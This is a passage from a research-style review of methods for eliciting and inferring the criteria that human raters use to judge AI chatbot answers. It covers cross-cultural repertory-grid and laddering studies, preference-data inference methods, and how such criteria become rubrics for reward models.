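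The developer can then randomly assign raters to a human or model interviewer, using the same answers and triads for both, and have coders sort the constructs without knowing who did the interview. It should compare which categories each group produced, how many words came from the interviewer, and how well the constructs predict choices the raters made separately. If the raters interviewed by the model agree more closely, that may be because the model gave them the same words.

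Another test could borrow from *LLMREI* (2025), in which chatbots interviewed people playing stakeholders in set scenarios about what a piece of software should do. A developer could give volunteers a card describing an odd construct, such as "drollness" in the sense that Yorke's teacher meant, and ask them to answer as someone who judges by it. The developer could then check whether the chatbot records the construct with its meaning intact or changes it to something like "engaging tone".

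## How the methods have worked across languages and cultures

A chatbot interviewer can lose a rater's meaning even within one language, for example by recording "drollness" as "engaging tone". Interviewing raters in several countries adds translators, more interviewers, and coders who may not speak the rater's language, and any of them can also lose the meaning. There is fairly good evidence that people in many cultures can do these interviews, but much less evidence that researchers can compare the criteria people name across cultures.

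Suppose a developer interviews raters in Germany and the United States. Several Germans distinguish answers that address them as "du", the informal "you", from answers that use "Sie", the formal "you". No American mentions this, since English has only one "you". The construct is useful for judging German answers, but the developer can't use it to compare how respectful the two countries find the chatbot. If the developer instead asks raters in both countries to score answers on a scale for "respectful", the averages can be compared, but they may not measure the same thing, because the Germans may be scoring pronouns and the Americans condescension.

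Researchers call criteria from within a culture "emic" and criteria imposed for comparison "etic". *Quantitative and qualitative research across cultures and languages* (2014) warns against comparing countries on Western concepts without checking that the concepts mean the same thing in each. One way to check is to add open questions to the fixed ones. Behr (2015) describes a project that asked people in web surveys in several countries how they had arrived at their answers. The researchers coded the replies to see whether people had understood the fixed questions in the same way. Asking "What made this answer respectful?" after people rate an AI's answer would probably get them to mention the pronouns it used.

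### Laddering across European countries

Ter Hofstede and colleagues (1999), in *International market segmentation based on consumer-product relations*, used data on yogurt from 11 European Union countries to find groups of consumers who linked the product's attributes with similar benefits and values. They found four groups that crossed national borders. Their model also allowed for response tendencies, such as reporting more links whatever the product.

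If AI raters are like yogurt buyers, an Italian who wants short answers may have more in common with a Dane who also wants them than with other Italians. But fitting one model to 11 countries requires using the same list of attributes, benefits and values in all of them, so the study could not have found a concern that only Greeks had unless that concern was already on the list.

Open laddering interviews don't have this limit. *Consumers' cognitions with regard to genetically modified foods* (1999) reports interviews about beer and yogurt with 400 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. In all four countries, people associated genetic modification with unnatural and untrustworthy products, even when no modified material remained in the food. The Danes and Germans generally gave more complex chains of reasons than the Italians and British.

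Grunert, Lähteenmäki and colleagues, in *Consumer perception of food products involving genetic modification* (2000), got "remarkably similar" results in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. People ranked descriptions of cheese, candy and salmon, then explained their perceptions through laddering. Some saw faster-growing salmon as a disadvantage, though a questionnaire designer could easily have listed it as an advantage.

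These studies show that laddering can reveal shared reasons without giving everyone the same list, at least among people in neighboring European countries who had probably heard the same public arguments.

### Grids from China, Denmark and India

For *Personal Usability Constructs* (2011), Hertzum, Clemmensen and colleagues interviewed 16 people in each of three countries, half of them software developers and half users. Each participant picked six programs they used regularly, including one that was fun and one that was frustrating, and compared them three at a time. Each interviewer came from the participant's own country. Participants could speak their native language or English, but had to record their constructs in English.

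This left the translation to the person who knew what the words meant. It also limited the study to people with reasonably good English, who were harder to find in China.

The interviews worked in all three countries, producing 661 constructs, or about 14 per person. The researchers sorted them into 51 categories, and 22 of these fell outside effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, the three parts of a standard definition of usability. The most common category was whether a program was for work or leisure. The kinds of construct varied somewhat by country:

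| Kind of construct | China | Denmark | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the program | 41% | 33% | 24% |
| Task or setting | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Experience of using it | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| Kind of user, or unclear | 7% | 8% | 6% |

Yet people from the same country didn't rate the six programs any more alike than people from different countries did. The average distance between people in the same role (developer or user) was about 5% smaller than between people in different roles, though. This is a reason for studies of AI outputs to include both experts and ordinary users in each country's sample, since otherwise a difference between roles could look like a difference between cultures.

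The overall test used Procrustes analysis, which can miss differences in the constructs themselves, as it did with Joe and Mary's cereals. In the detailed results, ease of use was prominent for the Chinese and Danish participants but not the Indian participants. Work versus leisure was a main dimension for the Chinese and Indian participants but not the Danish participants. Hertzum and colleagues urge caution about these details because they found no overall difference. They suggest that familiar software may have given everyone a common outlook, since 44 of the 48 participants chose Microsoft Word as their text program. Popular chatbots could have the same effect.

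Some of the national differences may have nothing to do with culture. The researchers followed local custom in paying the Chinese participants but not the others, and the Chinese named the most constructs (about 15 each, compared with 14 for the Indians and 12 for the Danes). Each country also had only one interviewer. Miller and colleagues (2005) point out that when interviewers work only in their own language group, a difference in interviewing style can look like a difference between cultures. Interviewing style could also explain why the Danes and Germans gave more complex reasons about modified food. A developer should use at least two interviewers per country and check how much their results differ.

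Two countries' answers can also differ by chance. If 10% of people in each country would name a certain criterion, and 16 people are interviewed in each, there's a 30% chance that it comes up in only one of them. So if one group mentions privacy and the other doesn't, the developer should ask the second group about it before calling the difference cultural.

Larger samples can reveal differences that small ones miss. Frandsen-Thorlacius, Hornbæk and colleagues (2009) found that 412 users in China and Denmark differed in how they understood and prioritized aspects of usability, and the Chinese users appeared more concerned about visual appearance. But elicitation can reveal differences that no prepared list covers. In *A Cross-Cultural Study of How Usability Professionals Experience the Usability*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues did 24 grid interviews about everyday systems with Chinese, Danish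 and Indian professionals. Most of the cultural differences they found involved constructs outside the usual definitions of usability.

### Dutch and Japanese designers compare pens

Tomico, Karapanos and colleagues (2009) combined triads with laddering in interviews with 17 Dutch and 16 Japanese industrial designers, mostly students. Everyone compared the same six pens. The Japanese interviews were in Japanese, and the interviewers translated the results into English. The Dutch interviews were in English, which the participants spoke well.

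| What the constructs were about | Dutch (190 constructs) | Japanese (201 constructs) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 20% | 34% |
| Visual appearance | 15% | 23% |
| Ease of use | 14% | 6% |
| Pleasure in operating the pen | 9% | 3% |
| What the pen says about its owner | 9% | 3% |
| Unexpected functions | 8% | 2% |

The groups were close on the remaining constructs, which were about usefulness and durability. Tomico and colleagues conclude that the Dutch designers thought more about first impressions and the Japanese designers more about long-term use.

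That may be right, but the choice of pens could be a simpler explanation. They came from the Japanese market, and Japanese participants in an earlier study had preferred them to 14 others. Someone who often sees such pens in shops is unlikely to remark that one contains three colors. A developer who translates American chatbot answers for raters in Vietnam could make the same mistake and conclude that the Vietnamese care about novelty, when the answers are just new to them.

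The percentages also pool constructs from people who each gave between 7 and 24. The difference on what a pen shows about its owner is about 17 constructs against 6, so two or three talkative people could account for much of it. The researchers also treated constructs that came up early as more important, but Yorke's science teachers most often gave their most important construct in the last third of the interview.

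Two researchers at a Dutch university sorted the constructs and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, but their agreement does not show that the constructs were translated accurately. Their broad categories followed an existing theory that separates practical qualities from those that offer stimulation or express identity. *A Comparative Study of Design Perceptions of Vehicle Cluster Instruments*, by Kalenahalli Sudarshan, Kauer and Bruder, used the same theory to sort constructs from India and Germany. This makes the countries comparable, but it reintroduces criteria that did not come from the participants after the interviews.

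### The evaluation grid method

In the 1980s, the Japanese researcher Junichiro Sanui combined Kelly's repertory grid and laddering in a single interview, called the evaluation grid method. It was used early on to evaluate living rooms. According to an excerpt from Ryuzo Furukawa's *Lifestyle and Nature* (2019), the method differs from Kelly's in that the interviewer asks which of the things being compared is better or worse and collects only the distinctions behind that judgment. Laddering then connects those distinctions to one another.

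With the deposit answers, the interviewer might show the renter A and C and ask which she would rather get. She picks A because it talks to her as an adult, which is her criterion. The interviewer asks what good that does, and her reason is that she keeps reading. The interviewer then asks how an answer can talk to her as an adult, and she says it has to skip the explanation of what a deposit is, which a grader can check.

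Asking raters which answer they prefer, and then why, is quicker than collecting neutral differences and asking about preferences later. It also suits AI training, where raters already choose between answers, so a developer would only have to ask why. But a rater may improvise her reasons, as in any laddering, and the interviewer still has to ask for the opposite pole. The method also misses differences that she notices but doesn't care about, even though they could matter a great deal to someone else.

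Tsuchida and Kozaka (2008) developed software that shows people pairs of items and draws their network of reasons right after the laddering. People can then correct the network, for instance by adding a missing link. The software also helps remove loops, although some people's reasons really are circular, as the Ugandan banana farmers' were.

### Where meaning and candor get lost

Opposites are especially easy to mistranslate. A translator who sees only the first pole will probably supply the dictionary opposite instead of the rater's own. Even when the translator sees both poles, translating the German "Sie" versus "du" as "formal" versus "informal" loses the question of whether a machine may address a stranger as a friend. Researchers should therefore keep the rater's original words beside the translation.

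Coders from different cultures can help catch mistakes. In the study of China, Denmark and India, the three interviewers, one from each country, each sorted the constructs into the 51 categories. They agreed with the original sorting to nearly the same degree (kappas of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.66), so none of them seems to have found the categories especially foreign. But they all read English labels. For AI outputs, at least one coder should work from the original language without seeing the translation.

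People may not name a standard that everyone around them shares. Naito (2012), in *Analyses of Personal Attitude Construct in Interpersonal Relations in Japan and Malaysia*, describes the cultural part of people's ideas about relationships as subtle and implicit, and notes that contact with foreigners makes the differences noticeable. If every answer shown to Japanese raters is properly polite, they may never mention politeness. An answer translated literally from English would give them a chance to object.

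Some people would rather not criticize a chatbot, especially to a stranger who may have built it. The evaluation grid might help because the rater can praise the better answer instead of criticizing the worse one. An interviewer could also ask what a friend might dislike about an answer. Neither idea seems to have been properly tested across cultures.

Repeated "why" questions rely on people linking causes and effects. Kilwinger and van Dam cite a suggestion by Reynolds and Olson that organizing experience this way may be mostly a Western habit, but their own interviews with farmers in Uganda give this little support. The farmers named seven attributes on average and produced 16 ladders, far more than the two or three that market researchers usually get. Kilwinger and van Dam think farmers may have more to say because they are experts on what they buy. People who can answer "why" may still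 not enjoy it, and they may find it harder to refuse an interviewer who is older or of higher status.

The Ugandan interviewers showed farmers cards with suppliers' names written on them. Someone who can't read could manage nine short names by ear or with pictures. But people who use chatbots by voice because they can't read would need to hear the chatbot answers as short recordings, probably two at a time.

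None of these precautions shows that two countries' constructs match. A more direct test is to translate a German construct and its examples, then have American raters use it to rank new answers. If they rank the answers roughly as German raters do, they have understood the construct, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The answers may need translating too, so it would be best to include some bilingual raters who can judge both versions.

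### Osgood's three dimensions

The best evidence for shared dimensions comes from a cross-cultural program led by the American psychologist Charles Osgood, which covered more than 20 language communities. In each one, the researchers asked teenage schoolboys for adjectives to go with 100 easily translated nouns, such as "house" and "trust". They kept about 50 adjectives that came up often and went with many nouns, paired them with opposites, and had other boys rate all the nouns on the resulting scales. Osgood, William May and Murray Miron published the main results in 1975.

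The scales came from local speakers instead of an English list. Because everyone rated the same nouns, the researchers could correlate a Finnish scale with a Japanese one without translating either. The same three dimensions appeared repeatedly: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (fast or slow).

This is impressive evidence that people in very different places share a basic structure of feeling. But several choices in the method favored broad dimensions. The researchers preferred adjectives that apply to almost anything, which excluded specific ones such as "says which figures are estimates". The boys then had to rate concepts such as trust on scales such as fast to slow, where the literal meanings help little and they had to rely on a general feeling. Averaging their ratings removed distinctions that only a few boys made. Schoolboys of similar ages may also be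 more alike than the adults around them.

The shared dimensions are too general for grading AI outputs. Raters in Germany and the United States could agree that a respectful answer is good but disagree about whether "du" is respectful. Osgood's design is still worth borrowing. A developer could elicit constructs separately in each country, have people rate a common set of translated answers on them, and look for constructs from different countries that order the answers the same way. The set would need dozens of answers to rule out chance matches.

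### What AI raters in different countries could say

Research on AI users in several countries has mostly relied on criteria supplied by researchers. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands about using chatbots for emotional support. Software translated the English questionnaire, and native-speaking experts reviewed the translations. People who had used chatbots for emotional support, 28.9% on average, rated statements about trust and privacy, benefits, and their use of the systems on five-point scales. They could also paste in a recent request for support. This produced 731 prompts in their own words, but the prompts were requests to a chatbot, not criteria for judging its replies.

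The shared scales made it easy to compare countries. British and American users were the most positive on all three sets of statements, and Dutch users were the least. After adjusting for age, social status and other characteristics, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation. Some of that could reflect response style, since people who readily agree with statements will score high on everything. Being available at all hours was the highest-rated benefit (4.26), but the survey can't show whether users would have named it themselves, or what they would have named instead.

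PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, let people say more in their own words. About 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 language models, all now old. They described how they wanted a model to behave and commented on their conversations. They also scored the models' answers and rated the importance of preset qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. But nearly all the conversations were in English, so PRISM, like the Chinese grid sample, doesn't show what people would have said in their first language.

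Community Alignment, a dataset that Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues released in 2025, has almost 200,000 comparisons by raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Most are in languages other than English. Raters chose among four answers and explained their choice in writing for about 28% of the conversations.

The researchers also addressed the problem of language models giving answers that are too similar. In a separate study of 15,000 people in the same five countries, they found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. They therefore prompted a model to write four answers reflecting different values. This gave raters a wider choice, but they saw only the differences the model produced when prompted for diverse values.

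Asking people to explain a choice is roughly the first step of an evaluation grid interview. It doesn't ask them for the opposite of their reason, why the reason matters or how to recognize it, so "more respectful" could still refer to a pronoun in one country and a shorter explanation in another. No published study seems to have used triads or laddering on AI answers in two or more countries. The grid comparisons that include China, India or Japan involved small groups, mostly of designers, developers and experienced computer users, and the Ugandan farmers had no comparison group in another country.

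A developer could start with Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 of its prompts. The developer could pick prompts on which raters within a country disagreed, interview 20 new people per country about the same four answers, and have local coders compare the constructs from the interviews with the raters' written explanations. If the interviews mostly repeated the explanations, a text box would be enough for the next country.

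## Inferring dimensions from preference data instead of asking

A developer with Community Alignment's almost 200,000 comparisons could also skip the interviews and use a computer to find which differences between the answers explain people's choices. This takes little extra work once the choices have been collected, and it doesn't depend on people being able or willing to state their criteria. But most pairs of answers differ in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference explains a choice.

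### What one choice leaves open

The formula that reward models use to turn two scores into the probability of a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a single score. To look for dimensions, a researcher replaces that score with a weighted sum, as in the test of the renter's constructs, but with features of the text in place of her constructs:

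P(A over B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ)

The researcher can calculate each difference d from the text but has to estimate each weight w from people's choices.

Suppose the renter picks landlord answer A over B. A says what to do first, is shorter and admits doubt about the deadline. If each of these differences counts as 1, the formula becomes σ(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), and very different weights explain her choice equally well:

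| What she cares about | First step | Brevity | Doubt | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first step | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Only brevity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Only the admission of doubt | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| The first step and doubt, though she dislikes short answers | 2 | −1 | 1 | 88% |

More choices help only if the answers combine the features in new ways. Answer F is a copy of A without the doubt, so a choice between A and F isolates the third weight. But A and F are both short and say what to do first, while B and E are long lists. In every pair from these four answers, the first two weights either appear as a sum or cancel out, so no number of choices among them could separate the two.

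Real studies have far more features than choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe each option with an embedding of 4,096 numbers and collect 20 choices per person. In their example, a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume the student wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and nothing in the Bradley–Terry model makes that a less likely reason. Any method that infers dimensions therefore needs an assumption about which differences are likely to matter.

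The model also assumes that one score per answer is enough to explain all the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when this is false, the target of training is the closest approximation the model allows, and pairs that people compare often count for more. This approximation can hide strong preferences. If half the raters give doubt a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2, they will split evenly on a pair that differs only in doubt. The pooled weight is then zero, although doubt decides everyone's choice.

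### Features from the differences between answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first look for recurring differences between the two answers in each pair, and only then bring in people's choices. They turn each answer into an embedding and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. Because of this limit, the features tend to be differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis and the other not.

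At this point the features have no names. For each feature, the researchers give a language model five pairs of answers where that feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the answers. A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. If its judgments don't track the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remained. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

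They applied this to seven datasets. The examples below come from Community Alignment, from LMArena (a website where visitors choose between two models' answers) and from HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in predicted win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |
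| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |

Inference from LMArena votes on refusals revealed a preference that an interview would probably miss. Many of these votes favored toxic content over a proper refusal, and few people would tell an interviewer that they judge answers this way. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 such choices and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing votes replaces the voters' criterion with the designer's, but the designer can at least see which preference is being overruled.

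The annotators' apparent dislike of sustainability probably doesn't reflect general hostility to environmentalism, since three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found answers that raised the subject where it didn't belong. For instance, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting or thrift shopping. A developer who saw only the label could end up with a chatbot that avoids sustainability even when people ask about it.

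The last row has a similar problem. The renter distinguishes between an answer that specifies which fact is uncertain and one that doesn't address the question, but the label covers both. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty.

To measure how much the features explain, the researchers used them to predict choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model 0.766. So few features achieving about two-thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing is impressive. But the share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so on some datasets the features don't capture most of what drives choices.

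There seems to be a trade-off between readable dimensions and accurate predictions. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied several methods to the choices of three AI judges. The same kind of autoencoder produced 18 readable features out of 32 and scored between 0.61 and 0.66 on the same scale. Networks trained directly on the judges' choices scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of their 32 features were readable.

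### Asking a language model to explain each choice

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used a more direct method in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), told it which answer the person had preferred in each, and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different labels, then merged them into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

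These 21 categories cover more than 89% of the labels GPT-4o generated. The paper presents this figure as the variation in preferences captured across individuals, but the researchers didn't compare individuals, so it shows only that the model's explanations were repetitive. Some categories are also very broad. "Clarity" contains 474 labels, including "situational awareness", and people can use "clear" for opposite preferences, as the two renters did.

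In a further check, 50 new people saw the answers, learned which one someone else had preferred and guessed why. They could select several reasons from a list containing GPT-4o's reason, reasons from other comparisons and "other". They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. So the explanations sound plausible to strangers, but none of the original raters took part, and Nisbett and Wilson argued that plausible explanations can be wrong even when people give them for their own choices.

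### Named dimensions that people can edit

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model propose dimensions before anyone makes a choice. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Pick 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for five reasons why someone might prefer each option.
3. Have the model merge the reasons into themes, and the themes into 10 or 15 dimensions with a description of each end.
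4. Have the model judge, pair by pair, which option has more of each quality, and turn these judgments into scores.
5. Find the direction in the embeddings that best matches the scores for each dimension.

The dimensions have two poles but aren't constructs in Kelly's sense. Under the instructions, each dimension must be a single quality that runs from absent to strong, such as "not humorous" to "very humorous". Contrasts such as humor against horror, which people often make when they choose a film, aren't allowed.

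The researchers then ran two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable of two actions in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. From each person's 20 choices, a computer estimated their weights on ten dimensions, such as privacy and tradition for the dilemmas, and humor and suspense for the films.

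A third of the participants only made choices. The others also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You value tradition adherence". One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change it on a five-step scale that ran, for films, from "prefer to skip" to "love". To test accuracy, the researchers predicted each person's choices from their other choices. These are the gains in percentage points:

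| What the computer used | Compared with | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and named dimensions | Choices and ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also which inferences people kept | Choices and named dimensions | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also people's five-step ratings | Choices and named dimensions | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row is good evidence that the dimensions contain something useful about people's preferences, but random directions are a weak baseline. A stronger baseline is a set of ten directions chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible. These directions did about as well as the named dimensions on films and slightly worse on dilemmas, so using the named dimensions made the result readable without reducing accuracy.

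The gains from editing are less certain. They depend on how much weight the computer gives people's edits relative to their choices, which the researchers tuned on other participants' data. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was clearly above zero. Edits helped most when the computer had data on only a few choices, which is when a developer would most want them.

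Participants who could edit also compared summaries of their preferences with and without their edits, and they preferred the edited version in both experiments. This includes the people who kept or removed inferences about films, even though their edits didn't improve the predictions. So a developer can't assume that a profile someone agrees with will predict their choices.

The participants also had to use the model's terms. Before the main task, they practiced applying the dimensions to five pairs, and the computer marked their answers right or wrong based on the model's scores. Someone with a different idea of "moral integrity" would have learned the model's meaning. Participants could reject an inference but could not add a dimension.

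Neither experiment used AI answers, but the researchers also ran the procedure on 50 AI responses and got 15 dimensions. These captured about 6% of what the researchers call choice variance, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. "Choice variance" is a misleading term, because it refers to variation in the embeddings of the options and involves no human choices. Most differences between two texts may not matter to anyone, so the 6% figure doesn't show whether the dimensions would predict people's choices well or badly.

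The list itself is also a concern. It includes conciseness, structure, clarity, depth, formality, sustainability, "actionability" and "practicality", and the last two overlap a good deal. It has nothing on accuracy, admitting doubt or condescension. Only one of the renter's three constructs, "says what to do first", has a near match in the list.

### Whose reasons they are

Movva and colleagues come closest to directly comparing inferred reasons with stated ones. Some Community Alignment raters had written why they chose an answer, and the autoencoder never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of a sample of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active for the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. Correcting for chance matches, as kappa does for coders, gives an agreement of about 0.41.

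That is fairly high, given that many explanations are a single short sentence. In one mismatch, a rater praised an answer about a Barcelona restaurant for mentioning local, sustainable ingredients, while the strongest feature was about "culturally specific or international framing". This rater liked a quality that counted heavily against answers across the dataset.

A language model can also predict a choice for the wrong reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human raters' critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer that people had preferred, its critique failed to match theirs 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. In one example, a human preferred an answer about the French Revolution because the other contained historical errors. A model chose the same answer but praised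 its better structure and called both answers factually correct.

Newer models may match people's reasons more often, but with only two answers to choose from, a wrong reason will still often lead to the right pick. Wang and colleagues also found that reward models learned to predict people's choices better when training also rewarded them for matching people's critiques. People's reasons therefore seem to contain information that their choices alone don't.

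So the reason a model supplies for a choice is a hypothesis about the rater. The rater may not even have had a reason, since Ghafouri and colleagues' classification of responses includes "non-attitudes", which people give only because the task requires an answer. A model that has to explain such a choice will still produce an explanation.

A feature can also predict choices without influencing them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a hidden trait, such as expertise, that affects both which answers users see and which they prefer. Experts may ask harder questions, get more technical answers and like those answers. A developer who concluded from this data that users in general prefer technical answers might give them to beginners, who may not like them.

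### What each approach can find

Inferring dimensions takes much less time per judgment than interviewing people. The procedure in *From Weights to Words* takes about four hours on four powerful processors for each new subject, while the budget for 30 interviews is 135 hours of people's time. This comparison assumes the developer already has preference data to test the dimensions on.

Even a large dataset can miss minority concerns. Vodrahalli and colleagues' cutoff removes any reason that applies to fewer than 1% of comparisons, which would include most concerns of blind users. Inference can find minority preferences if the data includes many choices from each person and links those choices to that person. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment raters preferred paragraphs to lists, although the group as a whole strongly preferred lists.

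Inference is clearly better than asking at finding dimensions that people use but can't or won't name, but it misses any dimension on which the answers don't vary. Movva and colleagues call the ways the answers do vary a dataset's "measurable preferences". Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions, yet the features inferred from PRISM are mostly about tone and refusal, while those from Community Alignment are about topics and values. This is probably because the researchers generated the answers differently, so a list of inferred dimensions partly reflects how the answers were generated.

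Triads have the same limit, but in an interview a rater can complain about what is missing from every answer, as Goffin's engineer did about training materials for nurses. Accuracy is another gap. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

Elicited and inferred labels also come from different sources. An elicited construct starts in the rater's words, and the interviewer can ask what they mean. An inferred label is a model's summary of a few pairs, and nobody can ask the original raters about it. The model may also have biases. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the AI judges favored answers that stressed concrete structures over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to favor the reverse. Similar biases might affect the reasons a model generates, especially when, as in *From Weights to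 Words*, it generates them without seeing any human choices.

### Testing both on the same choices

No published study seems to have both run full elicitation interviews with raters and inferred dimensions from the same raters' choices. A developer could do this with 30 raters who each choose one answer from each of 60 pairs, holding back 20 of each rater's choices for testing.

One team infers candidate dimensions from the other 40 choices per person and from any larger dataset the developer has. A second team, which hasn't seen the inferred list, interviews the raters about a separate set of answers. Half the raters do the interview before making their choices, and half do it after. The order is split because naming a construct may lead people to choose by it, and making a choice may lead them to name whatever justifies it. Each team then settles on 12 dimensions, describes each one and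 adds example answers for both poles.

New scorers rate all the answers on all 24 dimensions without knowing which list a dimension came from. Otherwise, the inferred features would have exact numbers from the autoencoder, while the constructs would still depend on someone's reading of a few words. The developer then predicts the held-back choices in four ways, using length alone, length with the inferred dimensions, length with the elicited dimensions, and length with both lists.

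If both lists together predict better than either does alone, each contains something the other lacks. Movva and colleagues made a similar comparison between their features and those from Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that prompts a language model for principles. Across five datasets, 34 of their 50 features and 21 of the other method's 50 still helped predict choices when the researchers used both sets together.

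Thirty raters may be too few to detect a small advantage. If two lists lead to different predictions for 120 of the 600 held-back choices, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is at least 3.6 percentage points. Cutting that margin to 1.8 points would take 120 raters. The extra 90 would only make choices, so the developer could still interview just 30 people.

If an inferred dimension predicts choices but nobody named it, an interviewer can show raters answers from both ends of the dimension and ask how they differ, without revealing the label. If an elicited construct doesn't predict choices, the developer should first check whether the answers varied on it. For example, "asks about my side of the story" would predict nothing if none of the answers did so.

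The last step is to edit one quality at a time to check whether the dimensions that predict choices also influence them. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) did something similar with language models' preferences among numbers and names. Weights from ordinary choices closely predicted the results for pairs that differed in only one feature (correlations of 0.94 and 0.88). But the features of numbers and names are easy to isolate. Removing the condescension from an AI answer will probably also shorten it, so the respectful version should be the longer one in some of the edited pairs.

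## Turning elicited dimensions into rubrics and rewards

Suppose the edited pairs show that the renter really does choose answers because they admit doubt. A developer still can't use "admits what it does not know" as a reward. Training requires scores for many thousands of answers, and she can't rate them all. Someone has to turn her construct into a rubric item that a stranger or a language model can apply without her. This takes six steps:

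1. Pick a construct that she uses consistently and that helps predict her choices.
2. Ladder down to the signs she goes by.
3. Write each sign as an item that a grader can mark as met or not met.
4. Have other people grade the same answers, and reword any item on which they disagree.
5. Give each item a weight.
6. Check whether the weighted items predict choices that nobody used in writing or weighting them.

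HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows what a finished rubric can look like. Physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion. But the physicians wrote down what they thought a good answer needed without going through triads or ladders.

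### Writing an item that strangers can grade

The renter's ladder ends in two signs, one for each pole, and each sign becomes a rubric item. An answer earns points if it "says that the deadline depends on where the user lives", which is the preferred pole, and loses points if it "gives one deadline as if it applied everywhere". The two items are distinct because an answer that never mentions a deadline meets neither.

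Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, list the rules their annotators followed. Rubric items shouldn't overlap, should together cover everything that matters, and should each state one objective requirement that a grader can check without looking anything up. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) justifies two of these rules by noting that overlapping items penalize one mistake twice and that an automated judge can't verify a fact the rubric leaves out. An item such as "Gives the right deadline" would therefore need to include the deadline.

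Items this specific apply to only one question, but they seem to work better than general ones. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had language models pick the better of two answers to HealthBench questions. The models did best with criteria written for each question. Broad criteria such as "accuracy" produced many ties because the models marked both answers as meeting them. However, the test was fairly easy for the specific criteria because Dhole created the bad answers by having a model follow criteria from unrelated questions.

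So the construct can carry over to new questions while the items change. For a question about a broken heater, "admits what it does not know" might become "says that the repair rules depend on the lease". A language model could draft these items from the construct, the ladder and a few examples. Dhole found that models wrote criteria closer to the physicians' when first given the physicians' criteria for similar questions.

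Next, other graders test the criterion. Suppose two people who have never met the renter apply "says that the deadline depends on where the user lives" to the six landlord answers. Both say yes to A and E and no to B, C and F. They split on D, in which the chatbot says it doesn't know the local rules but doesn't mention the deadline. They agree on five of the six answers, and we would expect them to agree on three by chance, so kappa is 0.67.

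Six answers are too few to trust that figure, but the disagreement shows that the item is narrower than the renter's construct, because she put D among the answers that admit something. The developer can ask her whether D tells her enough to know what to check, then reword the item to match her answer.

The same test can help choose a model to do the grading. Rezaei and colleagues collected human grades for two to six answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared several models' grades with them. The models did somewhat worse on expert science questions than on everyday ones.

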